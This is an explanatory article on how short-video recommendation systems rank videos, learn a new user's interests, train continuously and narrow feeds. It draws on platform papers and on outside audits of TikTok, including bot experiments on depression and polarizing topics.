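Recent work keeps more of this detail. *SWAT* (Yang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta, models a viewer who decides every second whether to continue. The probability of continuing is constant within a stretch of the video but can differ between stretches. If it is 0.9 per second for the first five seconds and 0.98 for the next five, 59% of viewers reach five seconds and 53% reach ten. Most of the viewers who leave do so in the first five seconds, which a prediction of average watch time wouldn't show. Replays extend the timeline beyond the end of the video. In a live test on a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, the approach increased watch time for the relevant groups of videos.

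Liu and colleagues want the ranking stage to receive probabilities for all four types of view. An average watch time of 30 seconds for a 60-second video could mean that everyone leaves halfway through, or that half the viewers swipe away immediately and the other half finish. In the second case, a platform might reasonably show the video to more people to find those who love it. On three public datasets, their system's average error was 1.9% to 8.5% lower than that of the best of nine existing methods, but they didn't test it on live users.

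Chang and colleagues try to separate interest from everything else that affects behavior. One part of their YouTube Shorts model predicts responses from only the video's length, the viewing session and the user's habits. Another part learns what those factors don't explain, and divides it into how much the person will watch, how likely they are to respond actively, and whether the response will be positive or negative. The final score leaves out the likelihood of an active response, because that response might well be a dislike.

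In a 14-day live test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so it is hard to say how much better the feed became. The model was slightly worse than the old one at predicting whether viewers would finish a video. The engineers see this as progress, since the old model could score well by exploiting people's tendency to finish short videos. The new model predicted completions better for videos longer than a minute, which supports their reading, but it was less accurate for shorter ones.

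### How the predictions become a ranking

The weighted sum that ranks the candidates can also include watch time, which goes in as an expected number of seconds rather than a probability:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{time}}\,E[\text{seconds}] + \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

Staff at the platform choose the weights, and changing just one can reverse the order of two videos. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, each expected second has a weight of 0.05:

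| | Axe restoration | Chisel tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected watch time | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Chance of a like | 2% | 10% |
| Score if a like has a weight of 2 | 1.00 + 0.04 = 1.04 | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Score if a like has a weight of 10 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 | 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.60 |

The axe video comes first with the lower weight and the chisel video with the higher one. They tie at a weight of 5. Dana's tastes and the model's predictions about her are the same in both cases. The order changes because the platform changed how much it values a like compared with a minute of her time.

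A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large number. X gives a second of viewing far less weight than a like, but ten expected seconds add 0.04 to a post's score, more than a 5% chance of a like adds.

TikTok's formula became public in 2021, when an employee leaked an internal document to the *New York Times*. Gizmodo reproduced the equation:

$$P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

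The press reports didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets $P$ as a predicted probability, $E$ as an estimated amount and $V$ as the value that TikTok places on the response, which would make the equation the same kind of weighted sum. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was meant for less technical employees. The document calls the equation "highly simplified", and the published version has no values for the weights. The document is useful mainly as evidence that TikTok was combining predicted watch time with likes and comments by 2021. According to Gizmodo, TikTok was aiming for more daily users and optimized the feed for time spent and whether people came back.

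### Different reasons for the same 27 seconds

The app records 27 seconds and a completion regardless of why Dana let the axe video play to the end. She may have enjoyed it, waited for a finished blade that turned out to be disappointing, or been trying to work out what the narrator was doing. She may also have been too shocked to look away after the restorer cut a hand, or have put the phone down to let the dog in. Short views are ambiguous too, because, as Chang and colleagues point out, someone may leave early after quickly getting what they wanted or because they were looking for something else.

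Their results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The part of the YouTube Shorts model that represents how much people watch had about the same value for videos that viewers liked and videos they disliked. The model needed the part trained on explicit reactions and surveys to distinguish them.

Platforms know that curiosity can be mistaken for interest. Chen and colleagues describe Kuaishou users who open or watch a video because of its cover or title, which the system wrongly records as interest. The system also wrongly records a lack of interest when tired users scroll past a video too fast to notice it. Both errors do the most damage to new videos, which have few other views to outweigh them. To correct a doubtful label, the engineers find established videos with similar content and estimate how much the user would like those. They then blend that estimate with the original label,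 giving the estimate up to half the weight. This helps if the user's earlier behavior is reliable. If Dana has often opened videos because of the same kind of title, the estimate will repeat the mistake.

Distress is harder to correct for because it can reliably hold people's attention. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* quotes the data scientist Guillaume Chaslot, who had reviewed a *Wall Street Journal* experiment with automated TikTok accounts. He said the algorithm can find the content a person is vulnerable to and will watch, whether or not they like it. Because the accounts were automated, the experiment could show how the feed responds to watching but not how often real people watch things that upset them.

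Likes are better evidence of a positive reaction, but they also depend heavily on who is watching. In the YouTube Shorts tests, the part of the model that used only video length, session and habits scored 0.186 at predicting likes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The part that estimated the match between viewer and video scored 0.072 alone, and the two together scored 0.319. Some of the gap between the two parts exists because the engineers trained the matching part only on what habits left unexplained. Even so, if a viewer never presses the like button, a missing like gives the system very little information.

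An unattended phone can produce the record that suggests the strongest interest. If a 20-second video loops for five minutes on Dana's kitchen counter, the app may log 300 seconds and a watch ratio of 15. Liu and colleagues note that their datasets can't distinguish deliberate replays from automatic looping or logging errors. Kuaishou's quantile method limits the damage because no view can score above 1, but the unattended loop still scores as high as a view by the most interested real viewer.

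Platforms can also ask people directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in the video feed where viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. By these ratings, Meta's earlier rules were right about only 48.3% of the videos they had identified as matching someone's interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised the figure to 63.2%, and its predictions now feed into the ranking score. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%.

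Survey answers describe how a video seems to people in the moment, which may differ from what they would want on reflection. Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond, but it can't learn from a survey that a video played while nobody was watching.

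## How the system learns a new user's interests quickly

A single view is weak evidence of a user's interests, but a short-video feed collects many views. It can also compare a new user with the millions of people who joined earlier and use each action almost as soon as it happens. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of recommendations on TikTok itself that could be linked to a person's earlier behavior. That share stopped rising after about 100 videos, although some of the early rise came from the study's method.

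### How weak evidence adds up

A person who spends 20 seconds on each video produces 180 reactions in an hour. Real use is similar. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) studied the records of 347 TikTok users. The median participant watched about 90 videos a day in 27 minutes, or roughly 18 seconds per video, and participants watched about 45% of videos to the end. Participants already averaged 107 videos on the first day in the records, but they followed 40 accounts on average by then, so some of the records probably begin after the person joined.

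Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a few reactions can go. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 2% of new users are interested in tool restoration. People with that interest finish 70% of the tool videos they see, and everyone else finishes 30%. Each finished video then multiplies the odds of interest by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. After $n$ finished videos, the odds are

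$$\frac{P(\text{interested})}{P(\text{not interested})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^n$$

| Tool videos finished | Probability of interest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 99% |

After three finished videos, the odds are still almost four to one against an interest in tools. After five, the user is more likely than not to be interested. A skip multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, so in this example it cancels exactly one finished video.

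A deliberate action, such as a follow, can count for much more than a finished video, though follows are much rarer than views. If 5% of interested viewers follow the creator of a tool video and only 0.1% of other viewers do, a single follow multiplies the odds by 50. That raises the probability that the user is interested from 2% to 51%, an increase that would otherwise take between four and five finished videos.

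The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every view as independent. If Dana's brother borrowed her phone and finished five tool videos, all five views would have the same explanation. Commercial recommenders also don't need to keep a probability for each named topic. They adjust embeddings and network weights, where many weak reactions in the same direction also add up.

A bigger obstacle is that few of the 180 reactions are to tool videos. If a feed drew evenly on 100 topics, Dana would see fewer than two tool videos an hour and would need almost three hours to see five.

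### Borrowing from people who behaved alike

The app can save much of that time by starting from a better guess than 2%. In the earlier example, Sam finished one video and got a recommendation based on what Ana had watched. With many more users, a new user's first reactions likewise place their embedding near those of people who reacted similarly. Perhaps 20% of the people who finished the same first few videos as Dana also like tool restoration. Starting from 20%, two finished tool videos raise the probability that Dana likes it to 58%, about the same as five finished videos would starting from 2%.

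Before Dana has reacted to anything, the app has to rely on cruder comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found that a model for Douyin's music service gave the most weight to new users' preferred genres, city, gender and age. For established users, it gave the most weight to what they had liked, finished and searched for, along with their user ID. The component that sets these weights uses how many days in the past week and month someone opened the app and how often they have interacted with it.

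TikTok says it gives account and device settings less weight. These results suggest that this could be true across all users but misleading about a new user's first session. They are not conclusive, because recommending songs on Douyin is a different task from filling TikTok's feed.

Zhu and colleagues also hide features at random during training, so the model must predict a heavy user's behavior from the limited information that was available when that person joined. In a live test of the full method, time in the app rose by 0.54% for new users and 0.43% for established ones. The margin of error for new users was about 0.37 percentage points, so their larger increase could be due to chance.

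### Showing videos the system is unsure about

A borrowed guess can be wrong, and a feed that always shows the video with the highest predicted score may never correct it. Suppose the first tool video appeared just as Dana's bus arrived, and she swiped it away. Her predicted interest in tools falls, the feed shows her recipes instead, and each recipe she finishes raises her predicted interest in recipes. She might have loved the next tool video, but the system never collects the evidence because it doesn't show her one. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google engineers, calls this a closed feedback loop.

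Engineers often treat the choice between exploring and exploiting as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has a limited number of plays and several machines with unknown payout rates. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far could miss a better one, but each play on another machine may be wasted.

One solution is the *upper confidence bound* rule. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The rule gives each option a score that deliberately overestimates its value, and the overestimate shrinks as evidence accumulates. A common version is

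$$\text{score}_i = r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

For topic $i$, $r_i$ is the share of videos that the user has finished and $n_i$ is the number shown. $N$ is the number shown across all topics, and $c$ sets how strongly the rule favors exploration. Here is an invented example for Dana after 33 videos, with $c$ set to 0.5:

| Topic | Videos finished | Finish rate | Uncertainty bonus | Score |
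|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Dance | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tool restoration | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The upper confidence bound rule selects a tool video because three views are too few to rule out a strong interest in tools. Ranking by finish rate alone would select another recipe. If Dana finishes the tool video, the score for tools rises to 0.97 and she gets another. If she skips it, the score drops to 0.72 and the feed goes back to recipes. Dance has nearly the same finish rate as tools but a lower score because the app has already tested it ten times.

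The rule is awkward for a platform that serves many requests at once, because the scores hardly change until feedback arrives and the rule keeps making the same choice. *Thompson sampling* instead draws a random value for each option from the range that the evidence makes plausible, then picks the option with the highest value. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses this method to select video thumbnails, because the random draws spread trials over several images even when feedback is late. It also gives each image a starting estimate from a model that rates visual quality, so that viewers see fewer poor thumbnails while the system learns. Basing a new user's starting estimates on the behavior of similar people likewise reduces poor early recommendations.

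*Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) proposes exploring by selecting a general characteristic before an individual item. A video feed could first pick a topic to test, such as tool restoration, and then look for a suitable clip.

Su and colleagues added a form of Thompson sampling to the ranking stage of a very large short-video platform. They replaced the predicted chance of finishing a video with a random draw around that prediction, and the draws varied more when the model was less certain. In a six-week live test, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. But the model was most uncertain about new and unpopular videos, and its uncertainty hardly differed between light and heavy users. The method therefore adds exploration for new videos but not for new users.

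Exploration is hard to justify with an ordinary test because it often reduces engagement at first. Its benefits also reach the comparison group, since a good video discovered with some users' help can then be shown to everyone else. To prevent this, Su and colleagues divided both users and videos into groups and showed each group of users only its own group of videos. Reserving places in the feed for new and little-watched videos more than doubled the number that later collected over 100 positive responses in a week without further help. In a separate four-week test, hiding a random part of the collection reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time.

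Improving a recommender's predictions doesn't guarantee that it will explore more. When Kuaishou tested a later version of its generative recommender, likes, follows, comments and other interactions rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%. But views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

### Joining an app built on follows

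A follow-based app has nothing to show Dana until she follows someone, so it usually starts by asking for her phone contacts. It compares their numbers with those of its members and suggests the members who match. Once she has followed ten of them, it can suggest the other accounts that those ten most commonly follow. A suggestion doesn't affect her feed until she follows the suggested account.

Importing contacts can work faster than learning from what a new user watches. If sixty of Dana's contacts already use the app and she follows them all, she can have a full feed within minutes, while an interest-graph app would still be testing popular videos. But those follows show only whom she knows. Contact import also depends on her friends having joined before her, so someone whose friends all use another app starts with an almost empty feed.

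TikTok lets users follow accounts but doesn't rely on those follows to fill the feed. In the donated records, the average number of followed accounts rose from 40 on the first day to 350 after 120 days of use, while the median share of views that went to followed accounts stayed at about 10%. Zannettou and colleagues suspect that TikTok limits how many videos people get from accounts they follow. On an app that shows only followed accounts, the same increase would have given users almost nine times as many sources.

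### How an action reaches the model

Dana's latest action can affect her recommendations before the ranking model trains on it, because the model takes her recent history as an input. When she finishes the axe video, the app adds that view to her history and can use it the next time it requests recommendations. Similarly, a chatbot uses a sentence someone has just typed without being retrained.

Training takes longer because it changes the model's *parameters*, the learned numbers that determine how it interprets a history. In many systems, engineers train a model on a large batch of stored data, put it into service, and repeat the process later. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a system that ByteDance built to shorten this cycle. It works in five steps:

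1. The system writes users' actions to one stream of data and the information the model uses for its predictions to another.
2. A program called a joiner matches each action with the right information. It uses a key for each request because the two streams can arrive out of order. It also keeps older information on disk, since someone may buy a product days after first seeing it.
3. Each matched record becomes a training example. Examples without a positive response can vastly outnumber the others, so the system keeps only a sample of them and later corrects its predictions for the imbalance.
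4. Training machines read the new examples as they arrive and adjust their copy of the model.
5. The system copies the changed parameters to the machines that make recommendations, which keep running during the update.

The last step is difficult because one model can take up several terabytes. Most of the model consists of *sparse* parameters, the embeddings for individual users, videos and other features. Only a small fraction of them change in a short period, so Monolith sends just those every few minutes. The *dense* parameters, the neural-network weights used in every prediction, change more slowly, and Monolith updates them once a day, when few people are online. The engineers calculate that sending 100,000 changed embeddings of 1,024 numbers each would take about 400 megabytes a minute.

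They tested the value of frequent updates on a public set of advertising data from the company Criteo. After training a model on five days of clicks, they simulated two more days with different intervals between updates. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that the model would rank a randomly chosen ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked:

| Time between updates | With continued training | Without continued training |
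|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Continued training helped, but updating every five hours produced most of the gain. Updating every half hour instead of every hour added only 0.02. This test gives little support for updating every few minutes, and people's taste in videos may change faster or slower than their clicks on ads. In a seven-day live test, continued training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% each day. That test also used an advertising model, and the engineers don't explain why the gain was so much larger.

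Monolith is also weak evidence about TikTok because the deployment Liu and colleagues name is BytePlus Recommend, a product that ByteDance offers to other businesses, though they mention short-video ranking as a use for such a system. Lan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that Douyin trains continuously. They trained their system for new videos on hundreds of billions of examples a day as the data came in.

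Monolith gives an ID its own embedding only after the ID has appeared a certain number of times, because a handful of examples isn't enough to train a good one. The threshold varies by model. Under a rule like this, a new user such as Dana might have no personal embedding at first, and her early recommendations would depend on her recorded actions and on what the model had learned from other people.

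### From 10,000 past actions to 100,000

ByteDance's ranking models can now use much more of a user's history. Douyin previously searched a long history for videos similar to the candidate and passed only those to the ranking model. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how that search was replaced with a direct comparison between the candidate and up to 10,000 past actions.

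The model gives each past action a relevance score $s_i$ for the candidate. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the embeddings of the actions, $x_i$. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{summary} = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the candidate is a chisel video, the frying pan and axe videos Dana watched might get most of the weight. For a recipe video, the weight would shift to other parts of her history. Each embedding represents both a video and what Dana did with it, so a video she liked can count differently from one she skipped.

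The method compares the candidate with every past action but never compares past actions with each other, which keeps the computation manageable for long histories. Going from 500 to 10,000 actions takes about 20 times as much computation, compared with about 114 times for a standard transformer. Recent actions were the most useful. When the engineers shortened histories for training, keeping the latest actions improved predictions, but keeping a random selection did not.

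In September 2026, *SequenceO1* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to 100,000 actions, which a Douyin user can easily accumulate in a year. The new system still compares each candidate directly with the latest 10,000. It also compresses the full history into a *sketch*, a summary made up of roughly 1,000 embeddings. The sketch is the same for every candidate, so Douyin can calculate it once and reuse it for up to an hour. Dana's last swipe can still affect the next request, because the system doesn't reuse an old copy of her recent actions.

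Each system had a month-long live test on Douyin, the first against the search-based system and the second against the 10,000-action system. By the second test, the 10,000-action system also used a separate summary of older behavior.

| Change on Douyin | 10,000 actions, all users | 10,000 actions, low-activity users | 100,000 actions, all users | 100,000 actions, low-activity users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
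| Activity over 30 days | +0.12% | +0.37% | +0.20% | +0.55% |
| Time in the app | +0.93% | +2.01% | +1.50% | +2.15% |
| Finished videos | +3.35% | +5.50% | +2.33% | +3.20% |
| Likes | +1.83% | +2.44% | +2.36% | +3.57% |
| Dislikes | not reported | not reported | −6.98% | −8.31% |

These are large gains for an established app, and the drop in dislikes suggests the feed did more than hold people's attention. The 10,000-action system also increased the number of content categories per user by 1.6%, so reading more history didn't narrow feeds by that measure. The new system cost about 17% more to run than the one it replaced.

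People who used Douyin less gained more on every measure in the table. In the paper on 10,000 actions, Guan and colleagues attribute this to better personalization when recent behavior is sparse. These users aren't necessarily new, since someone who opens the app twice a month may have years of history. Dana has no history to draw on during her first evening. A long history is more likely to help when she returns after a long break or resumes a hobby she last watched videos about in the winter.

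### What being forgotten would require

At 100,000 actions a year, an interest that Dana has dropped would disappear from a history of the latest 10,000 actions in about five weeks, but would stay in a history of 100,000 for a year. For someone who watches 90 videos a day, with one recorded action per video, it would take almost four months to disappear from the shorter history and about three years from the longer one. These limits come from Douyin, and TikTok's may be different.

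Suppose Dana watched dozens of videos about a relative's illness and now wants no more of them. Swiping past new ones gives the model evidence against the topic, but it doesn't remove the old views. The topic may fade as her recent behavior starts to outweigh those views, but because they still count, it could come back quickly if she stops to watch a similar video. Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit included automated accounts that reject a topic for a while and then start watching it again.

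Deletion could work better than waiting. The model repeatedly rereads a user's history, which is a list of records, so if the platform deletes the illness videos from that list, the next sketch won't contain them. With SequenceO1, an old sketch would expire within an hour. A reset button could work this way if it deletes the records the ranking model reads.

Data's influence on the model's parameters is harder to remove. By the time Dana asks the app to delete some of her viewing records, training may already have used them to adjust her own embedding, the embeddings of the videos and the network that makes predictions for every user. Deleting the records doesn't reverse those adjustments. The surest way to remove the records' influence would be to retrain the model without them.

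Monolith deletes the embeddings of users who have been inactive for a set period, a feature its engineers added to save memory. This doesn't help someone who wants to keep using the app but have it forget one subject.

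## How strongly feeds narrow: what outside audits measure

The feedback loop between viewer and recommender can narrow a feed quickly. Suppose tool restoration videos make up 5% of Dana's feed. She finishes 60% of them and 40% of everything else, and the app fills each new batch in proportion to what she finished in the last one. Each batch multiplies the odds of a tool video by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Tool videos make up 29% of the feed after five batches and 75% after ten, although Dana's taste hasn't changed.

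If nothing interrupted this loop, Dana would end up seeing only videos about tools. An app can interrupt it by reserving places in the feed for other subjects, and so can Dana by getting bored. Outsiders can't see the rule or the reserved places, but they can measure how quickly the share of matching videos grows and the level at which it stops growing.

That share measures *narrowing*. It doesn't measure *drift to extremes*, where the videos on a topic become more radical or darker over time, or harm, which depends on whether the viewer ends up worse off. A feed that is three quarters woodwork is narrow, but it may be neither extreme nor harmful.

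### Two tests from 2021

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. According to 9to5Mac, a technology site that published much of the newspaper's narration, the journalists gave each bot a set of interests but never entered them into the app. The bot checked videos' hashtags and images for those interests, stopped to watch the videos that matched, and replayed some of them.

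One bot, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. The 15th video, less than three minutes in, was the first sad one, and the bot played it twice. Another appeared 23 videos later. Around video 80, the feed began showing videos about love and breakups, but the bot swiped past several of them and stayed on videos about anxiety and depression. After 224 videos, or 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos it saw were about sadness or depression.

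TikTok objected that the bots weren't representative of real users, which is a reasonable point about an account with only one interest. Another problem is that the newspaper didn't publish a detailed description of its experiments, as Aarne (2022) points out in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*. Aarne tried to repeat the depression test in November 2021 for a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. Aarne's bot saw two depression videos in almost six hours, the first at around the 700th video.

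Aarne concluded that TikTok had probably changed its system in response to the newspaper. The following month, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. But the bot also gave TikTok very little to learn from, so the feedback loop may never have started. It wasn't logged in, and it watched every other video to the end, whereas kentucky_96 had swiped some away. Aarne's other bots had a similar problem. One set up to favor Finnish politics was shown so few political videos that it skipped 99.83% of its feed.

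Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, used a more careful design in the summer of 2021. They ran pairs of accounts in which one followed other accounts, liked certain videos or watched them for longer, while its twin only scrolled. They also ran pairs in which both accounts only scrolled, and about two thirds of the posts those twins saw were different. Anyone comparing a single active account with a single idle one could easily have mistaken this randomness for personalization.

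Across the 39 completed scenarios, following had a stronger effect than liking or watch time, even though the active accounts followed just one random creator in every second session. In one scenario, three of the four creators who appeared most often in the active account's feed were people it didn't follow. TikTok seems to have used the follows to find similar creators. Likes and watch time had about equal effects, and their order differs between the paper's abstract and its results section. Liking videos at random had less effect than liking videos on a consistent theme. Location mattered more than language. Accounts in the United States mostly got English videos whatever language they had selected.

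The *Wall Street Journal* had concluded that watch time was by far the most important signal. Both results could be right, since a follow can count for more than a view but is much rarer. Boeker and Urman's audit is less informative about how much feeds narrow, because they gave their bots such popular interests, including football, food and cats, that the idle twins saw plenty of those videos too.

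Both tests are now out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly. In the newer tests, accounts that liked videos got a more varied feed at first, and it turned strongly towards their interests only after about 1,000 videos.

### A week with 42 bots

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurement of the loop in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026. They ran 42 bots with American locations between June and August 2024. A third were assigned an interest in gaming, a third in food and a third in both. Each bot watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week, in sessions of around 100 with breaks of 20 to 30 minutes.

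A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether the video matched the bot's interest. If it did, the bot liked the video, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the bot watched 5% to 10% of the video and moved on. The researchers used a statistical test to find the point at which matching videos suddenly became more common.

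| | Gaming | Food | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of videos before the feed shifted | 66 | 140 | 93 |
| Matching videos as a share of all videos watched | 67.4% | 52.3% | 67.2% |

Most feeds shifted within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. To judge how much had changed, Baumann and colleagues compared each feed with those of bots that had the other interest. Food never exceeded 4% of a gaming bot's feed, and gaming never exceeded about 10% of a food bot's. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a feed full of food has less room for gaming than an ordinary feed. The researchers wanted to include bots with no interests, but TikTok kept removing them, so they also compared each feed with its own beginning, before the shift. The increase was still large.

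To find where the feeds leveled off, they calculated how often a matching video followed another match and how often it followed a video that didn't match. If $a$ is the chance of a match after a non-match and $b$ is the chance of a match after a match, the long-run share of matches is

$$\pi = \frac{a}{a + (1-b)}$$

For gaming, $a$ was 0.67 and $b$ was 0.684, giving a share of 68%. For food, $a$ was 0.497 and $b$ was 0.56, giving 53%. In both cases the next video depended only a little on whether the last one had matched, so TikTok was mixing in other subjects at a fairly steady rate instead of alternating between long runs. Baumann and colleagues conclude that about a third of a feed stays unrelated to the user's interest even when amplification is strongest. But the formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, so these shares don't prove that the narrowing had stopped, and the researchers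 acknowledge that it might continue in a longer study.

The average also hides big differences between bots. Two bots with each interest started on or around each date, and these were their shares of matching videos:

| Start date, 2024 | Gaming bots | Food bots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 53.0%, 55.2% | 36.5%, 37.9% |
| 12 June | 55.0%, 66.0% | 50.3%, 74.7% |
| 28 June | 64.8%, 63.7% | 65.4%, 48.6% |
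| 7 July | 76.3%, 91.5% | 85.5%, 62.5% |
| 16 July | 84.8%, 91.9% | 59.4%, 71.1% |
| 26 July | 90.9%, 89.2% | 84.7%, 82.3% |
| 9 August | 85.3%, 77.8% | 66.3%, 63.7% |

Three gaming bots got feeds that were more than 90% gaming videos, so TikTok evidently didn't reserve a third of every feed for other topics. Bots that started in late July also had much narrower feeds than those that started in early June. TikTok may have changed its system over the summer, or creators may have posted more videos on the bots' topics. With two bots per cell, it's hard to tell why the feeds differed, but a researcher who had tested only in June would have reported a much weaker effect. The columns average about 75% and 63%, well above the headline figures, so videos must have been counted differently for the two sets of figures.

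Feeds can also narrow by nearly dropping one of a user's interests, as happened to some bots with two. On average, these bots' feeds settled at 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other videos. But one bot got 91% gaming and 2% food, while another got 81% food and less than 1% gaming. Both were instructed to respond to the two subjects in exactly the same way. The same could happen to Dana if tools got an early lead over recipes.

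As their feeds filled with matching videos, the bots saw fewer new hashtags. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming bots, −0.8 for food bots and −0.71 for bots with both interests. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because gaming videos tend to reuse gaming hashtags. The matching videos were also longer and had fewer likes. Boeker and Urman had expected popularity to fall in the same way but found no consistent decline.

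One of these bots came across 3,110 gaming videos in about ten days and was scripted to like and replay every one and follow its creator. Because the bots always did all three, the study can't show which action narrowed the feed. Its percentages describe how TikTok responds to a very clear signal, stronger than most people send. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) went further, using an automated account that learned by trial and error which actions steered the feed. TikTok showed that account twice as much negative mental-health content as it showed a comparison account.

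### When the feed drops a topic

TikTok has little reason to limit gaming and food videos, which are popular and mostly harmless. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested more contentious subjects: the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics. The audit ran 68 accounts through American servers in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts represented a position for or against a subject, and cooking served as a neutral comparison.

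Each account began by searching for its topic and watching 25 videos that agreed with its position. A day later, it began browsing the For You feed for up to an hour a day. A newer language model, GPT-4.1, identified each video's topic and position from its audio transcript as well as its description. The account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the others after a second or two.

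Half of the main accounts started with searches for both cooking and a polarizing topic. Videos on these topics soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on the polarizing topic, but this had hardly any effect.

The other half searched only for the polarizing topic but still responded to cooking videos that turned up in the feed. Eight accounts per topic saw the following numbers of videos over 15 days:

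| Topic | Videos on the topic | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed at about 60% to 80%, apart from two brief dips |

A feed can therefore narrow sharply without focusing on the subject a person first looked for. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the pattern, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have similar totals. But hashtag totals build up over years, and many of the vaccine videos may date from the pandemic. The number of new videos on each topic during the test would have been a better comparison.

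The results also depended on which side an account took. Accounts that began with videos from flat-earth believers got many more flat-earth videos, mostly supportive ones, while accounts that began with debunking videos got an average of eight in 15 days. Accounts that began with anti-vaccine videos got an average of two videos about vaccines. For US politics, accounts on both sides mostly got videos that matched their side, and the mix didn't become more one-sided over time.

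Another four accounts watched both pro-Trump and anti-Trump videos. Their feeds favored the anti-Trump side from the start and moved slightly further that way over nine days. Pecher and colleagues caution that news events in January 2026 may have influenced this. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues reported a skew towards Republican content in 323 earlier experiments with automated accounts (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, 2026 preprint). The two studies tested different periods with different scripts, so neither establishes a permanent political leaning. A feed can also skew because one side posts more videos, or more popular ones.

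### What real viewing records add

Researchers can use bots to test causes. If two accounts differ only in whether they follow creators, and their feeds differ by more than the usual randomness, following caused the extra difference. But unlike people, bots don't tire of a subject or open the app because a friend sent them a video. Most of these bots also used TikTok's website, although most people use the phone app. Kaplan and colleagues addressed that problem in their "Not Interested" audit by running cloned accounts in the app.

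Donated records come from people with normal habits and mixed interests, but they don't include the feed a person would otherwise have seen. If Dana's feed fills with woodworking videos, the algorithm may have steered her towards them, or she may have become interested in woodworking for some other reason.

The TikTok users who donated their records to Zannettou and colleagues finished about 45% of videos and abandoned most of the others before the halfway point. Co-author Franziska Roesner told UW News (2024) that people finished 55%, which reverses the paper's figure. The share of finished videos stayed about the same over time, between 30% and 50% for most participants, but average daily use rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to 50 minutes after 120 days, and people liked more videos.

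Finished videos did not increase, although an increase would be one likely result of feeds becoming steadily better matched to people's tastes. The longer hours aren't clear evidence of better matching either, because people who lost interest in TikTok would have been less likely to have long records to donate, which may partly explain the rise in the average. Participants also finished fewer of the videos from accounts they followed but liked more of them. Roesner suggests that people may like a friend's video to show support even when they don't much want to watch it.

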